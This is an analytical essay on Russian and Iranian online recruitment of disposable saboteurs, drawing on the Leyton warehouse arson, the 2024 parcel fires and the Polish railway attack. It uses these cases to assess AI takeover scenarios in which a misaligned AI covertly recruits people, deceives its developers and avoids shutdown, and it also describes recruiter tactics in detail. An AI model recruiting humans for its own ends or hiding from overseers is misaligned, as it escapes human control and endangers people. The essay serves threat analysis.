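# Remote state recruitment of saboteurs and spies as a precedent for AI-directed human operatives

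## How states hire strangers online, and the argument from this to AI

In remote state recruitment, an intelligence service, or someone acting for one, hires people over the internet to carry out physical tasks in another country. The tasks range from photographing a military base to arson and murder, and the two sides often never meet. Russia has used the method across Europe since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Iran and other states use it too. A *recruiter* is the person or account that finds someone and signs them up. A *handler*, often the same person, gives the recruit tasks, checks the results and arranges payment. Officials call many recruits *disposable agents*, meaning untrained people who are hired for one or a few tasks and whose arrest the handler accepts.

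The practice interests people who worry about AI because a handler abroad works through messages and money, and an AI system can send both. If a stranger using a Telegram account can persuade someone to burn a warehouse, perhaps software using the same account could too. How far that inference holds depends on what the handler actually does and how much other support the handler has.

### Why states turned to strangers

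Before 2022, Russian intelligence in Europe relied heavily on officers who posed as diplomats. European governments then expelled most of them. In *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update*, McCallum (2024), the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said that more than 750 Russian diplomats had been expelled, the great majority of them spies. He said Russian services had turned to proxies they met online, including private intelligence operatives and criminals. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) said the services find proxies on social media, instruct them over encrypted apps and offer them cryptocurrency.

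The usual explanation is that Russia's intelligence services lost staff while the Kremlin wanted more done. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, argues that the services had to disrupt arms shipments, gather intelligence and sway public opinion at once with fewer professionals, so they chose quantity over quality. CNA likens the result to an engineering design that replaces one expensive custom part with many cheap off-the-shelf parts. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) cites Western officials interviewed by the Financial Times. They say that recruiters for the Wagner mercenary group who used to sign up people in poor Russian regions to fight in the war now look for Europeans short of money.

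Messaging apps let states recruit this way with little effort. A speaker quoted in RUSI's *‘Disposable’ operatives for hire are a new menace for western countries* (2026), a notice of a Guardian article, says a handler need not even be in the same time zone as the agent. Most attempts fail, but each takes only a few minutes of typing. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence research centre, calls this approach "trash fishing".

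Hiring strangers also helps a state deny involvement. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes how planners can break an operation into small, isolated parts and give each to a person with little or no connection to an intelligence agency, who may not know what the part is for. This hampers *attribution*, which means establishing who ordered an act with enough confidence to respond to it. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) cites a study of Russia-linked operations in which 95% of the people researchers identified had no formal ties to Russian intelligence.

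The expulsions probably explain why Russia expanded the method when it did, but not why the method works. This explanation deserves a little caution because it comes largely from officials of the governments that expelled the Russians, who have reason to credit the policy with large effects. It also cannot account for Iran, which McCallum described in 2024 as making the same extensive use of criminals. The RUSI commentary suggests that Russia may have learned from states under sanctions, including Iran. An opinion piece in The Moscow Times (2026) argues that only the technology is new, since Soviet services also started agents on low-level work.

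### From advert to larger task

The fullest public record of a recruiter at work comes from journalists who posed as a potential recruit. *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) describes an investigation by OCCRP, a network that investigates organised crime and corruption, and four partner newsrooms. Their reporters invented Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian who worked part-time as a land surveyor and wanted extra income. They gave him a family, hobbies, a social media profile and a fake scan of an identity document. In July 2024, they wrote as Ivanov to a Telegram account named Privet Bot ("Hi Bot").

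An advert had led him there. Grey Zone, the largest Telegram channel associated with Wagner, with 550,000 subscribers, had carried adverts for Privet Bot at least eight times in a year. They also appeared on smaller channels, Facebook and the gaming platform Steam. The latest one showed industrial fires in Romania and credited them to pro-Russian saboteurs, but the footage came from unrelated accidents.

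That advert was open about its politics, but others hide the nature of the work. According to The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries*, reporters from the outlet Vot Tak found offers of an "easy side job" in ordinary job-search chats and counted more than 20 million such adverts in the first months of 2026. Recruiters also watch pro-Kremlin channels for candidates, and *Putin's secret terror in Germany* (Urbancik, 2025) reports that a single like can draw their attention. Ukrainian military intelligence sees the same approach on WhatsApp and Discord, according to УНН's *россия вербует агентов в ЕС через Telegram, WhatsApp и Discord* (2026).

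Ivanov's screening then began with preset menus for his language and country, after which a person seems to have taken over. The recruiter asked whether Ivanov was working alone, and thought it was a pity that he was, since a group could do more. He asked for a name, date and place of birth, current location and proof of identity, and accepted the fake scan. He also asked about military service and weapons, whether Ivanov had ever killed anyone or committed crimes, and whether he understood how serious the work was, but he never asked about Ivanov's political views.

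Recruiters often do little vetting. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, which reports on a workshop of police, researchers and journalists in Warsaw in November 2025, describes several undercover contacts over Telegram in which recruiters asked only for a copy of a passport or a few basic details, and verified nothing. They then sent a list of possible tasks and asked the would-be recruit to pick one.

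Ivanov's first task was to make a petrol bomb, test it in a forest and send a video. The task had no target or victim, but it would have shown the recruiter that Ivanov could follow an instruction. Other recruiters start with smaller requests. Meduza's *‘We need eyes and ears’* recounts how a journalist from Novaya Gazeta Europe approached a different Telegram bot, whose operator asked for photographs of military movements, along with maps and guidebooks. The operator answered "Let's start small" when asked whether the information was for sabotage.

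A distant handler can check the work only through the video. Recruits were to be paid in cryptocurrency after completing a mission and sending the video. Vot Tak's recruiters also wanted video reports before paying. The check is weak because a recruit could presumably try to pass off old accidents as sabotage, as Privet Bot's own advert had done.

The recruiter offered Ivanov larger tasks early on, without waiting for the small one. He would be paid $10,000 and up per mission, and the recruiter asked which he could handle: burning a Ukrainian military vehicle, burning a truck with military equipment, or killing someone. Ivanov accepted the two arsons. The recruiter said a civilian car was not worth calling a mission, preferred NATO equipment, and quoted $10,000 for each person killed. When Ivanov asked for other ways to earn, the recruiter suggested fuel depots. When Ivanov asked for an address,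 the recruiter told him to propose targets himself, and the journalists stopped at that point.

OCCRP showed the transcript to officials at five security agencies in Germany, Estonia, Austria and Latvia. Four said it closely resembled cases they had seen of the Kremlin recruiting saboteurs online. The fifth, Latvia's State Security Service, would not comment on the account but said Russian services had used Telegram in several cases.

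The exchange is good evidence of how recruiters open a conversation, but much weaker evidence of what happens next. No filming or payment took place, and OCCRP did not connect Privet Bot to any specific act of sabotage or establish who ran it. Court records provide some of the missing evidence. A Latvian court convicted young men of espionage for, among other things, spying on a NATO air base in 2022. The court named Russian military intelligence, the GRU, as their employer, and according to case files the reporters saw, recruitment took place on Telegram.

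How often recruits progress from small tasks to large ones is disputed, as is whether they are "disposable". The Moscow Times opinion piece argues that Russian services hope their low-level agents will progress, and treat them accordingly. Schuurman (2026) studied 145 people involved in sabotage and similar acts in Europe and found that more than a third took part in several operations and over a quarter worked in more than one country. These figures suggest that handlers keep using many recruits after the first job. Most of the people studied had only one known operation, and either arrest after that job or a handler's indifference could explain this.

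### The argument about AI

The inference from this record to AI has four steps:

1. A handler needs only text and payment.
2. An AI can produce both.
3. Recruits need not know who employs them.
4. So an AI could direct people to carry out physical tasks.

An *AI-directed operative* would be a person who carries out physical tasks that an AI system chose and assigned.

The Privet Bot exchange shows why the first premise is attractive. The recruiter only typed. He was brisk, sometimes rude, and gave Ivanov no training, equipment or address. But the exchange ended before a handler might have needed to do more. A source at a German security agency told OCCRP that long chains of middlemen make recruitment hard to trace. A handler who uses these *intermediaries*, people who pass tasks, money or materials between handler and recruit, relies on more than text and payment. If serious operations usually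 depend on them, the premise holds only for approaches and small jobs, not for the operations that matter most.

The second premise is easier to assess for messages than for payments. Current AI systems write fluently in any language a recruit is likely to speak, and the recruiter's side of the Ivanov conversation did not require much skill. An *AI agent*, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, email and payment accounts, can send money if it has some, but that leaves open where the money would come from and who could freeze it.

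The German source supports the third premise, saying that low-level agents often cannot tell whether they work for organised crime or for a secret service. Ivanov's case is less clear, because the recruiter never named an employer but his side was plain from the advert. The "easy side job" adverts are better evidence, at least for the stage before the private chat turns openly to arson.

Even if all three premises hold, it follows only that an AI could direct people, not that it would get what it wanted from them. This gap matters less for a state. A spokeswoman for Estonia's security service told OCCRP that these attacks succeed if society panics, even if little burns, and participants in the Warsaw workshop said that even a botched attempt spreads fear and ties up police. But an AI that needed a particular machine installed in a particular building would gain nothing from a botched attempt.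 To reach the conclusion that worries people, the argument needs a further premise about reliability, and the Privet Bot exchange contains no evidence on it.

### Why an AI would need human hands

The worry is about a *misaligned* AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It might do a great deal through computers alone. But servers have to be housed, powered and repaired, and robots cannot yet do most of that work.

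In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agree on this starting point but on little else. Cotra notes that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which so far are not very useful. She suspects their software limits them more than their bodies do. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too, because robot hands cannot match the human sense of touch and a robot that breaks down after a week cannot replace a worker who lasts thirty years. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to sustain themselves without human labour within ten years. Lee gives that less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

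Both forecasts leave a period before then in which a capable AI would depend on people. Cotra raises the possibility that an AI could direct unskilled workers step by step through head cameras and earpieces, so that they would need no expertise. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people. He doubts that anyone would put up with it, and thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, rather than the thousands Cotra imagines, because the jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a repair, for example, somebody has to be in Chile. In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also mentions unskilled workers coached by an AI as a possible step towards a robot economy.

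These scenarios describe an AI that already runs much of the economy. Earlier writing on AI takeover considered how an AI might recruit people covertly on its way to power. Holden Karnofsky gave a clear version in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on the blog Cold Takes. He called his main point unoriginal, so the idea is older than this well-known statement of it. Karnofsky assumed AI systems no cleverer than people, but with perhaps hundreds of millions of copies working together against humanity. To the objection that software has no body, he replied that such systems could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property, which the authorities would find hard to notice because it would look like any other human property. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response on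 the Effective Altruism Forum, highlights the same step, in which the AIs gather their resources at physical sites safe from human interference.

Karnofsky's allies do very different work from Ivanov's. Renting a building is legal, and police don't investigate it until something else goes wrong, whereas they investigate arson the same night. The state cases are therefore a close precedent for an AI that recruits people to destroy something or hurt someone, but a looser one for an AI that recruits them to sign a lease. Ordinary remote work may be a better comparison for such inconspicuous tasks.

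### A state's tool, or an AI acting for itself

Discussions of AI and recruitment often conflate two possibilities that have little in common beyond recruiting people through online chat. A state could use AI to write adverts, answer strangers and pick out the promising ones, while its officers choose the targets and its treasury pays. Or a misaligned AI could recruit people for its own ends, with no intelligence service supporting it, and would have to deceive its own developers as well as others.

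States would have to change little to use AI in online recruitment. Privet Bot already used preset menus for its opening questions, though a Telegram bot need not use AI, and a person apparently handled the rest. Replacing that person with AI would save wages and let one officer run many more conversations, but it would not give Russia any new ability. In his 2025 speech, McCallum said that states exploit AI to manipulate elections and sharpen cyber attacks, and did not mention recruitment. He spoke separately of a possible future risk from autonomous AI systems that escape human oversight and control.

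Evidence that a state could use AI to recruit people is easily confused with evidence that an AI could recruit them on its own. A demonstration that an AI can hold a recruiter's conversation would provide most of the evidence needed for the first claim. For the second, it would establish only the text half of the second premise, and leave open where the money would come from, why the system would seek recruits, and whether anyone would shut it down first.

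The known cases bear on different steps of the argument. The London warehouse arson of March 2024, in which a recruit took direction by text, tests whether text and payment are enough. The parcel fires of 2024 and the attack on a Polish railway in 2025 are evidence against this, because those operations needed a state. *False-flag recruitment* in Ukraine, where a recruiter pretends to act for a different employer or cause, tests whether people will work for someone when they are mistaken about who it is. Iran's online recruitment of Israelis produced many recruits but few serious results, so it tests how much the conclusion matters even if the premises hold.

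Three cases offer evidence on whether an AI can do the handler's job. AI agents hire people through the marketplace RentAHuman, and an AI hired and managed staff at Andon Market. Both cases involve instructions and pay. In a July 2026 test, an AI used only text to press a real software maintainer who had never agreed to work for it. People set the AI's overall task in all three cases, so they are evidence about what such systems can do with people, but only indirect evidence about an AI that recruits for its own ends.

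## The London warehouse arson of March 2024: a recruit directed by text

In March 2024, Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old cocaine dealer who lived with his parents in Leicestershire, sent men he had never met to burn a warehouse in Leyton, east London. Two Ukrainian-owned companies used the warehouse to ship parcels, aid and Starlink satellite equipment to Ukraine. Earl was working for a Telegram account run on behalf of Wagner. Police recovered many of the messages and much of the case came to trial, so the case offers a rare view of what a handler did after the opening conversation. The main official account is Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025).

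### From a Wagner channel to a fire

Earl made the first approach. On 23 June 2023 he joined AP Wagner Chat, a Russian-language Telegram channel with 47 other members, and the judge says he was quickly in contact with two profiles, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation* says he told Wagner he was willing to undertake missions. Sources differ on when this became a working relationship. NBC News' *Russia's latest war tactic* dates his first message to the account to March 2024, and says he wanted to join Wagner as a hired fighter until the handler proposed operations in Europe instead. The BBC's *Why small-time criminals burned a London warehouse for Russia's mercenary group Wagner* reports that he asked another pro-Russian account that month whether he would need to speak Russian to fight in Ukraine, since he knew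 about 30 words.

OCCRP's journalists appear to have written to this same account under the name Valeri Ivanov, judging by the Grey Zone adverts that the judge cited. The trial therefore connects the account to an actual fire. The journalists exchanged messages with it three months after police arrested Earl, so it was still recruiting then.

Prosecutors described the handler behind the Privet Bot account as a man working for Russian intelligence (Associated Press, 2025), and the judge wrote of "anonymous recruiter proxies". Some coverage nevertheless called Privet Bot a chatbot, and *Ringleader behind arson attack and kidnap plot was 'groomed' by Russian chatbot* (Gardham, 2025) reports that Earl's own barrister used the word in court. The label probably comes from the account's name and its automatic opening menus. The distinction matters because, if software had written the messages, the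 case would be strong evidence that an AI can do a handler's job.

On 16 March, Privet Bot sent Earl what it called the first task. The handler identified the warehouses, said that the people there supported Ukraine, and asked for photos and videos of the buildings and their owners the same day. The handler also asked whether Earl could get into bank accounts holding money for Ukraine, and whether he knew like-minded people in Britain and Europe. They wrote mostly in Russian, and Earl used Google Translate.

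Earl then looked for people to do the work and found Jake Reeves, a cleaner at Gatwick Airport, in a Telegram group for connecting criminals. Reeves brought in Nii Mensah, whom he knew from college. Mensah contacted Earl, received images of the site and offered three people and a car. Mensah invited Jakeem Rose, who lived near him, and Ugnius Asmena, who was effectively homeless. Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother. The jury later acquitted the driver.

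They bought petrol on the way. Shortly before midnight on 20 March, four days after the first task, Rose set the fire while Mensah streamed video of it to Earl. A lorry driver who had been trying to sleep beside the warehouse fought the flames with an extinguisher. Sixty firefighters attended, and residents had to leave flats about five metres from the warehouse wall. Nobody was hurt. The occupants lost nearly £200,000, and the judge put the overall damage at about £1.3 million.

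### An unhappy handler and unpaid recruits

About half an hour after the fire started, the handler messaged Earl "Excellent". He later complained that Earl had "rushed into burning these warehouses without my approval", and said this made it impossible to pay. He wrote that they could have burned much more with better coordination. The handler told Earl that he, the handler, would have to approve the next fire and know the time and place in advance.

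The handler complained that the attack was too early and too small. In the messages the BBC published, he had asked only for pictures, so Earl may have acted before he was told to. Lotta Hakala, an analyst at Finland's security service, told the Associated Press that Russian services try to keep strict control of such operations but sometimes fail. The complaint could also have been an excuse not to pay, because the handler had seemed pleased at first. Participants in the Warsaw workshop told RUSI that recruits often do not receive the promised sums. The teenager who burned an IKEA in Vilnius in 2024, for example, got a used car instead of €10,000. Both explanations may be partly right. In either case, the handler could punish Earl afterwards by withholding money, but could not stop him on the night.

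Exactly what each man was owed is unclear. NBC News puts the fee for the fire at roughly $8,000. Reeves told a probation officer that he was due £8,000, while Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000. Earl told a psychiatrist that he received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. The three men gave their figures to people writing reports for the court, so they had reason to distort them. A message from Earl to Reeves lists £1,000 for the warehouse. The judge found no evidence that Mensah received the £20,000.

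The men below Earl were furious, but the work continued. Within two days the handler had turned Earl's attention to a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair, both owned by Yevgeny Chichvarkin, an exiled Russian businessman who had criticised Putin. Earl got someone to film the premises, and discussed burning them or blowing them up and kidnapping Chichvarkin so that he would face prison in Russia. Earl also asked around for someone to burn a warehouse in the Czech Republic.

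Earl seems to have set his own prices. He quoted Reeves £5,000 for the wine shop but agreed to £25,000 with Ashton Evans, a small-time dealer in South Wales who bought cocaine from him. Evans later told police that he had only pretended to go along with Earl to get a refund on poor-quality drugs. The judge thought Evans had hoped to profit from the plot, but she accepted that Reeves may have kept talking about Mayfair to get the money he felt he was owed for the first fire. The handler, who saw only what Earl passed on, could hardly have known which of them intended to act. Even so, the judge concluded that the Mayfair attack would very likely have gone ahead without the arrests.

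### Three weeks from fire to arrest

Local detectives at first investigated the fire as an ordinary arson. Ten days later, another warehouse belonging to one of the companies burned in Madrid. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed* says this second fire led the Metropolitan Police's Counter Terrorism Command to take over. Its officers arrested Earl in a car park in Leicestershire on 10 April, 21 days after the London fire.

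The group had left a lot of evidence. Security cameras filmed Mensah and Rose at the warehouse, and traffic cameras helped police trace the car, which was registered to its driver. Rose dropped a large knife with his DNA on it. Earl's phone held 5,702 instant messages, including some with Privet Bot, and the messages showed who had recruited whom.

Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty and became the first people convicted under the National Security Act 2023, which covers work for foreign states. A jury convicted Mensah, Rose and Asmena of aggravated arson, which here meant setting the fire without regard for the danger to life. It convicted Evans of failing to tell the authorities about the Mayfair plot. The judge sentenced all six on 24 October 2025.

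| | Who brought him in | Arrest | Custodial sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | Approached Wagner himself | 10 April 2024 | 17 years, including 2 for cocaine |
| Reeves | Earl, online | 18 April 2024 | 12 years |
| Mensah | Reeves, a friend | 19 April 2024 | 9 years |
| Rose | Mensah, a friend | 1 August 2024 | 8 years, plus 10 months for the knife |
| Asmena | Mensah | 1 August 2024 | 7 years |
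| Evans (Mayfair plot only) | Earl, who sold him drugs | 22 May 2024 | 9 years, including 3 for drugs |

Police did not catch the handler, and the judge remarked that the operation had exposed no Russian national to discovery or capture. If the same people ordered both attacks, the Madrid fire may have been their worst mistake. NBC News reports no suggestion that Earl's group was linked to attacks elsewhere in Europe, so the choice of target, which Earl's recruits did not make, was the connection that alerted detectives.

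### How much of the recruiting Earl did

The handler recruited only one of the five men convicted over the fire, Earl, who had approached him first. Earl, Reeves and Mensah found the others. The handler is known to have provided a target, a reason for attacking it, a lot of flattery and some money, but he sent no equipment and nobody to help.

The case strongly supports the premise that a handler needs only text and payment, at least for a simple arson. The operation took four days from the first task, despite a language barrier and a recruit with no training. An AI system could have removed the language barrier by writing to Earl in English.

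The case gives weaker support to the idea that text can bring together a crew. Earl found Reeves online, but from there the chain ran through a college friend, a neighbour and a mother's acquaintance. Mensah knew whom to ask, and these people had some reason to trust him when he asked at short notice. A handler abroad, human or AI, has no such friends, but may not need them if its first recruit can subcontract. The difficulty for an AI would then be finding one person like Earl, rather than five people willing to start a fire. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), a study by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, found that roughly 90% of 172 known perpetrators in such operations acted with at least one other person.

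Subcontracting also creates risks for the handler. Every extra person can make mistakes or reveal the plot, and instructions change as they are passed down. A European intelligence official told the Associated Press that middlemen sometimes add their own increasingly dangerous ideas. Earl was already asking Evans for an introduction to the Kinahans, an international crime family. These risks matter most to a handler who needs one particular result.

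### Whether anyone would volunteer without a flag

Accounts differ on why Earl first wrote to Wagner. ICCT places his group among the "believers", a minority in its data who held clear pro-Kremlin views and in some cases approached Russian intelligence themselves. His barrister said that he was lonely, craved praise and was "easy meat" for the handler. The judge rejected the claim that Wagner had groomed him. She found that his main motive was greed rather than ideology, and that his expressions of support for Russia may have been "role play".

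The judge had seen far more of the evidence than anyone outside the trial, so her finding deserves the most weight. ICCT's label certainly does not fit the group as a whole, since the Central Criminal Court sentenced the other four on the basis that they did not know whom the fire was for. But greed alone does not explain Earl's conduct well. When police arrested him, he had 885 grams of cocaine and about £20,000 in criminal cash, and a screenshot on his phone showed a further £58,000 in cryptocurrency. A few thousand euros seems a small reward for the risk he took. The handler had promised much more, including riches and passports, and Earl also appears to have wanted to feel important. The day before his arrest, he told Privet Bot that he could be its best spy and asked for faster work. The judge also thought he believed he had become part of something significant.

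If that is right, Earl responded to Wagner's fame at least as much as to Russia's cause. An AI recruiting for its own ends would have neither, unless it pretended to be someone else. It would have no channel like Grey Zone through which someone like Earl could find it, and no obvious way to make a promise of citizenship believable. It might also find it harder to keep a recruit it had failed to pay. Earl kept working after the handler refused him the full fee, and it is hard to imagine him doing so for an anonymous account.

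The other four men are better evidence for the argument about AI, because they did not need loyalty to a state to take part, and the fifth may not have either. Reeves said someone online had told him only that the target was a "bad person". He and Mensah went ahead for money, and Reeves carried on after learning that Wagner was behind the job.

A later London case shows that even a recruit who deals directly with the handler need not be committed to a cause. In May 2025, Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian, set fire to a car and two properties connected with Keir Starmer, then the prime minister. According to an analysis in The Moscow Times, he took his orders from a Russian-speaking account called El Money, whose owner the court never identified. He began in autumn 2024 with posters and graffiti. El Money later offered him £500 to spray-paint a car and £2,000 to burn one, and told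 him how important the target was only after the last fire. Lavrynovych needed money, and nothing in the analysis suggests that he was looking for a cause.

El Money, however, took roughly half a year to move from posters to arson, and only one accomplice was convicted at trial. Earl had a crew at the warehouse within four days of his first task, and afterwards offered to recruit thousands more people. Earl's existing criminal contacts explain part of the difference, and two cases cannot establish a rule. Still, the cases suggest that an employer can hire people without claiming to represent a state, if it is willing to find its own recruits and work up to serious tasks slowly. It would be less likely to get someone like Earl, who did most of the organising himself and kept asking for more work.

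## The 2024 parcel fires and the 2025 Polish railway attack: operations that needed a state

Dylan Earl's crew needed petrol, a car and an address. Two other operations that governments blame on Russia came much closer to killing many people, and both needed things that Earl could not have received over Telegram. In July 2024, parcels posted in Lithuania caught fire on their way through Germany, Poland and Britain, one shortly before it was due to go onto a plane. In November 2025, an explosion destroyed part of a railway line in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the damaged section.

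### Four parcels from Vilnius

The fullest official account of the parcels is a statement by Lithuanian prosecutors on the website of VSD, the country's security service. On 19 July 2024, a Lithuanian citizen posted four parcels in Vilnius containing home-made incendiary devices. Two went by DHL cargo plane towards Britain, and two by DPD lorry to Poland. One caught fire at Leipzig airport early the next morning, one in a lorry in Poland the following night, and one in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham about a day later. The fourth device failed, and officers seized it intact.

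The fires did less than half as much damage as the one in Leyton. BNS's *Nagrinėjant padegamųjų siuntų bylą apklaustas vienas DHL vadovų* (2026), a report from the trial in Vilnius, gives the prosecution's figures: almost €400,000 in Britain, €126,000 in Germany and almost €62,000 in Poland. But a DHL security director told the court that the company had been lucky, because the plane at Leipzig was late. It should have left at 5:30 a.m., and the parcel ignited at 5:43. He said a fire in the air would have been much worse.

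The organisers seem to have planned more attacks. Investigators found that the network had sent two test parcels to the United States and Canada, and they intercepted two more in Amsterdam. Police also seized explosives that they suspect were for other attacks. ICCT reports that a courier in the parcel plot had carried explosives between Lithuania, Germany and Poland in food tins. According to Polish authorities, the GRU wanted the explosives for drone attacks, including during matches at the 2024 European football championship.

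### Who did what, and what they knew

Prosecutors say the organisers split the work into small tasks, such as carrying materials, hiding them and activating the devices, and gave these to people who mostly did not know one another.

Yaroslav Mikhailov, a Russian wanted in his own country since 2015 for arms trafficking, is accused of coordinating the parcel fires. LRT's *How Vilnius became the hub of GRU's parcel bomb plot* (2025), an investigation by the Lithuanian broadcaster and partner newsrooms, reports that he controlled the Telegram account that ran the operation. European security sources told the journalists they believe the GRU recruited him sometime after 2015. He is also accused of directing the fires at the Vilnius IKEA and a Warsaw shopping centre in May 2024.

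The journalists traced the materials to a different set of people, contacts of Aleksandr Miroshnikov, a former Soviet submarine commander who has since died. He used a network of former sailors to get household goods to Vilnius as supposed deliveries for relatives, and the devices were hidden inside. One of his associates, Andrei Baburov, runs a St Petersburg company that helps Russian firms get round sanctions. Baburov told the journalists he did not know about any explosives.

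People below the organisers carried, stored and posted items. Much of what the public knows about them comes from two trials, in Vilnius and Warsaw. The Baltic Times' *Vilnius court continues hearing in terrorism trial over incendiary device shipments* (2026) and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian bomb plot defendant says he was acting on Russian handler's orders* (2026) both report testimony.

| | Alleged part | What he says | Source |
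|---|---|---|---|
| Eldaras Salmanovas | A visitor from Russia asked him to send a parcel from Estonia to Latvia | Denies the charges; his partner thinks the visitor sent it himself | The Baltic Times |
| Vasilijus Kovačas | Took a parcel from a locker in Riga to Vilnius | It was an unpaid favour and he did not know the contents | The Baltic Times |
| Vyacheslav Chebanenko | Prepared four parcels in a rented flat in Vilnius | He feared drugs but did not suspect explosives | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
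| Daniilas Jencius | Moved a bag of cosmetics and other items from a store to a park in Kaunas | He knew it was illegal but thought it a minor crime | BNS |
| Aleksandras Šuranovas | Posted the parcels under a false identity | Denies the charges | BNS |

The organisers first planned to send the parcels in late June, but according to LRT, Šuranovas got lost in a new apartment complex and could not find the flat where the parcels were. Chebanenko then had to make the devices safe and move them to storage in Kaunas. Another Ukrainian, Vladyslav Derkavets, activated them in Vilnius a month later.

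Chebanenko gives a different account, in which he refused to activate the devices, Mikhailov was furious, and Chebanenko then left them in the boot of a Lexus as instructed. He has an obvious reason to play down his part, and he first told investigators that the trip to Vilnius was his own idea. He also says that officers drove him to interrogations with a bag over his head, and that he often just agreed with them. Whichever version is right, the organisers suddenly needed somewhere to keep the devices and another person to activate them, and they found both within a month. A handler with only a chat account would probably have had to start again.

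The couriers' claims of ignorance are fairly believable, since the organisers had good reason to tell them nothing. Šuranovas's claim is harder to believe because law enforcement links him to the IKEA and Warsaw fires, and LRT says he supplied more incendiary devices to the teenager who set those fires.

### How far the organisers relied on messages

Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together across borders, says in *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026) that the suspects were recruited and instructed through an online messaging service and often paid in cryptocurrency. In this description, the plot sounds much like Privet Bot's offers to Valeri Ivanov. The testimony suggests that personal contact mattered more than Eurojust's description implies, and the Lithuanian prosecutors also say that the organisers found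 people through acquaintances.

Jencius's recruitment came closest to the online model. He had gone to Kaliningrad, a Russian territory bordering Lithuania, because his mother had cancer, and he advertised online that he could carry things across the border. A man who called himself Tomas replied, but the two met in person. Tomas paid him 50,000 roubles, about €500, to take SIM cards to Kaunas and bury them in a cemetery. Jencius could not find the right grave, so he got instructions by phone to bury them at the zoo instead. On a later trip, a taxi was waiting for him on the Lithuanian side of the border, and Tomas met him again in Kaliningrad on his return to pay him.

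The others describe even closer ties. A family contact in Russia had recommended the man who asked Kovačas to fetch the parcel. The person who approached Salmanovas sometimes visited him at home. Chebanenko says Mikhailov assured him that there were no drugs and that Mikhailov would not set him up, because they were friends.

According to the accounts given in court, none of these four worked for a stranger he knew only through messages. Defendants may prefer to describe a crime as a favour for a friend, and nobody has published a similar account for all the suspects. But Kovačas had a copy of Baburov's passport on his phone, which is consistent with the operation having relied on personal networks, though he says it was there for administrative reasons.

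### From 15 suspects to two trials

DHL traced both of its parcels to Vilnius and passed what it knew to the Lithuanian authorities. Germany, Lithuania, Poland, the Netherlands and Britain then formed a joint investigation team through Eurojust, with help from Estonia, Latvia, the United States and Canada. In September 2025, Lithuanian prosecutors announced that they had charged 15 people (Euronews, 2025). By March 2026 the joint team had identified 22 suspects, including five whom Poland had already sent for trial.

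The division of labour described above is still largely an allegation. The trial of five men opened in Vilnius in April 2026, and Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026) reports that all five pleaded not guilty, although Jencius told the court that he admitted everything except knowing that he worked for a terrorist group. According to Diena.lt's *DHL padegamųjų siuntų byla*, the judges were still reviewing the recordings on 7 October, and one contained calls to delete messages.

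Investigators have been better at finding couriers than organisers. Officers describe the five men in Vilnius as operatives and intermediaries, and say that the organisers are in Russia, beyond their reach. Mikhailov is thought to be in Azerbaijan.

### The railway attack

The Warsaw–Lublin railway line is a main route for aid to Ukraine. ICCT says three Ukrainians blew up part of the track in November 2025 to derail trains. They had entered Poland to carry out the attack and returned to Belarus immediately afterwards. RUSI mentions two Ukrainian suspects who fled to Belarus and several other people whom Poland detained. The numbers may differ because the sources differ on whom they count as an attacker.

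One of the three reportedly had a long relationship with Russian intelligence and had taken part in a failed explosives attack on a factory in Ukraine, so he was far from a disposable agent. A handler could learn much more from that history than from an online chat like Ivanov's. The service may have used him despite the failed attack because it is hard to find people it already trusts who are willing to use explosives.

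Poland's prime minister blamed Russian intelligence within days. The government closed the last Russian consulate in the country and sent thousands of soldiers to guard infrastructure. The main suspects escaped to Belarus, a close ally of Russia, which kept them away from Polish interrogators but probably also made it easier to decide whom to blame. Their escape leaves the public dependent on what Polish officials have said, so the case is weaker evidence than the parcel fires about how handlers and recruits worked together.

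### What an AI could buy

The two operations required things a handler could not send as text or payment: prepared devices, storage and transport across borders, people the intelligence service already knew, and a country to flee to.

Storage and transport would be the easiest for an AI to get. The parcel network used ordinary services: a holiday flat, a parcel locker, a taxi and two commercial couriers. Jencius was advertising himself as a courier before anyone from the network contacted him, and an AI agent with a payment account could have answered the same advert. But the network also needed people to put things into cars, collect them from parks and meet Jencius in Kaliningrad. An AI would have to hire someone for each handover, and any of these people could look in the bag, which matters far more if it holds a bomb than if it holds legal computer parts.

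An AI could not buy the devices as an ordinary service. It might know a lot of chemistry and electronics, but somebody would still have to obtain the materials and do dangerous work without attracting attention. Criminals sell weapons and explosives, but an AI that approached them online would have to work out whether a seller was competent, a swindler or an undercover police officer, with no trusted person to go and check. Using only petrol, as in Leyton, would limit it to much simpler attacks.

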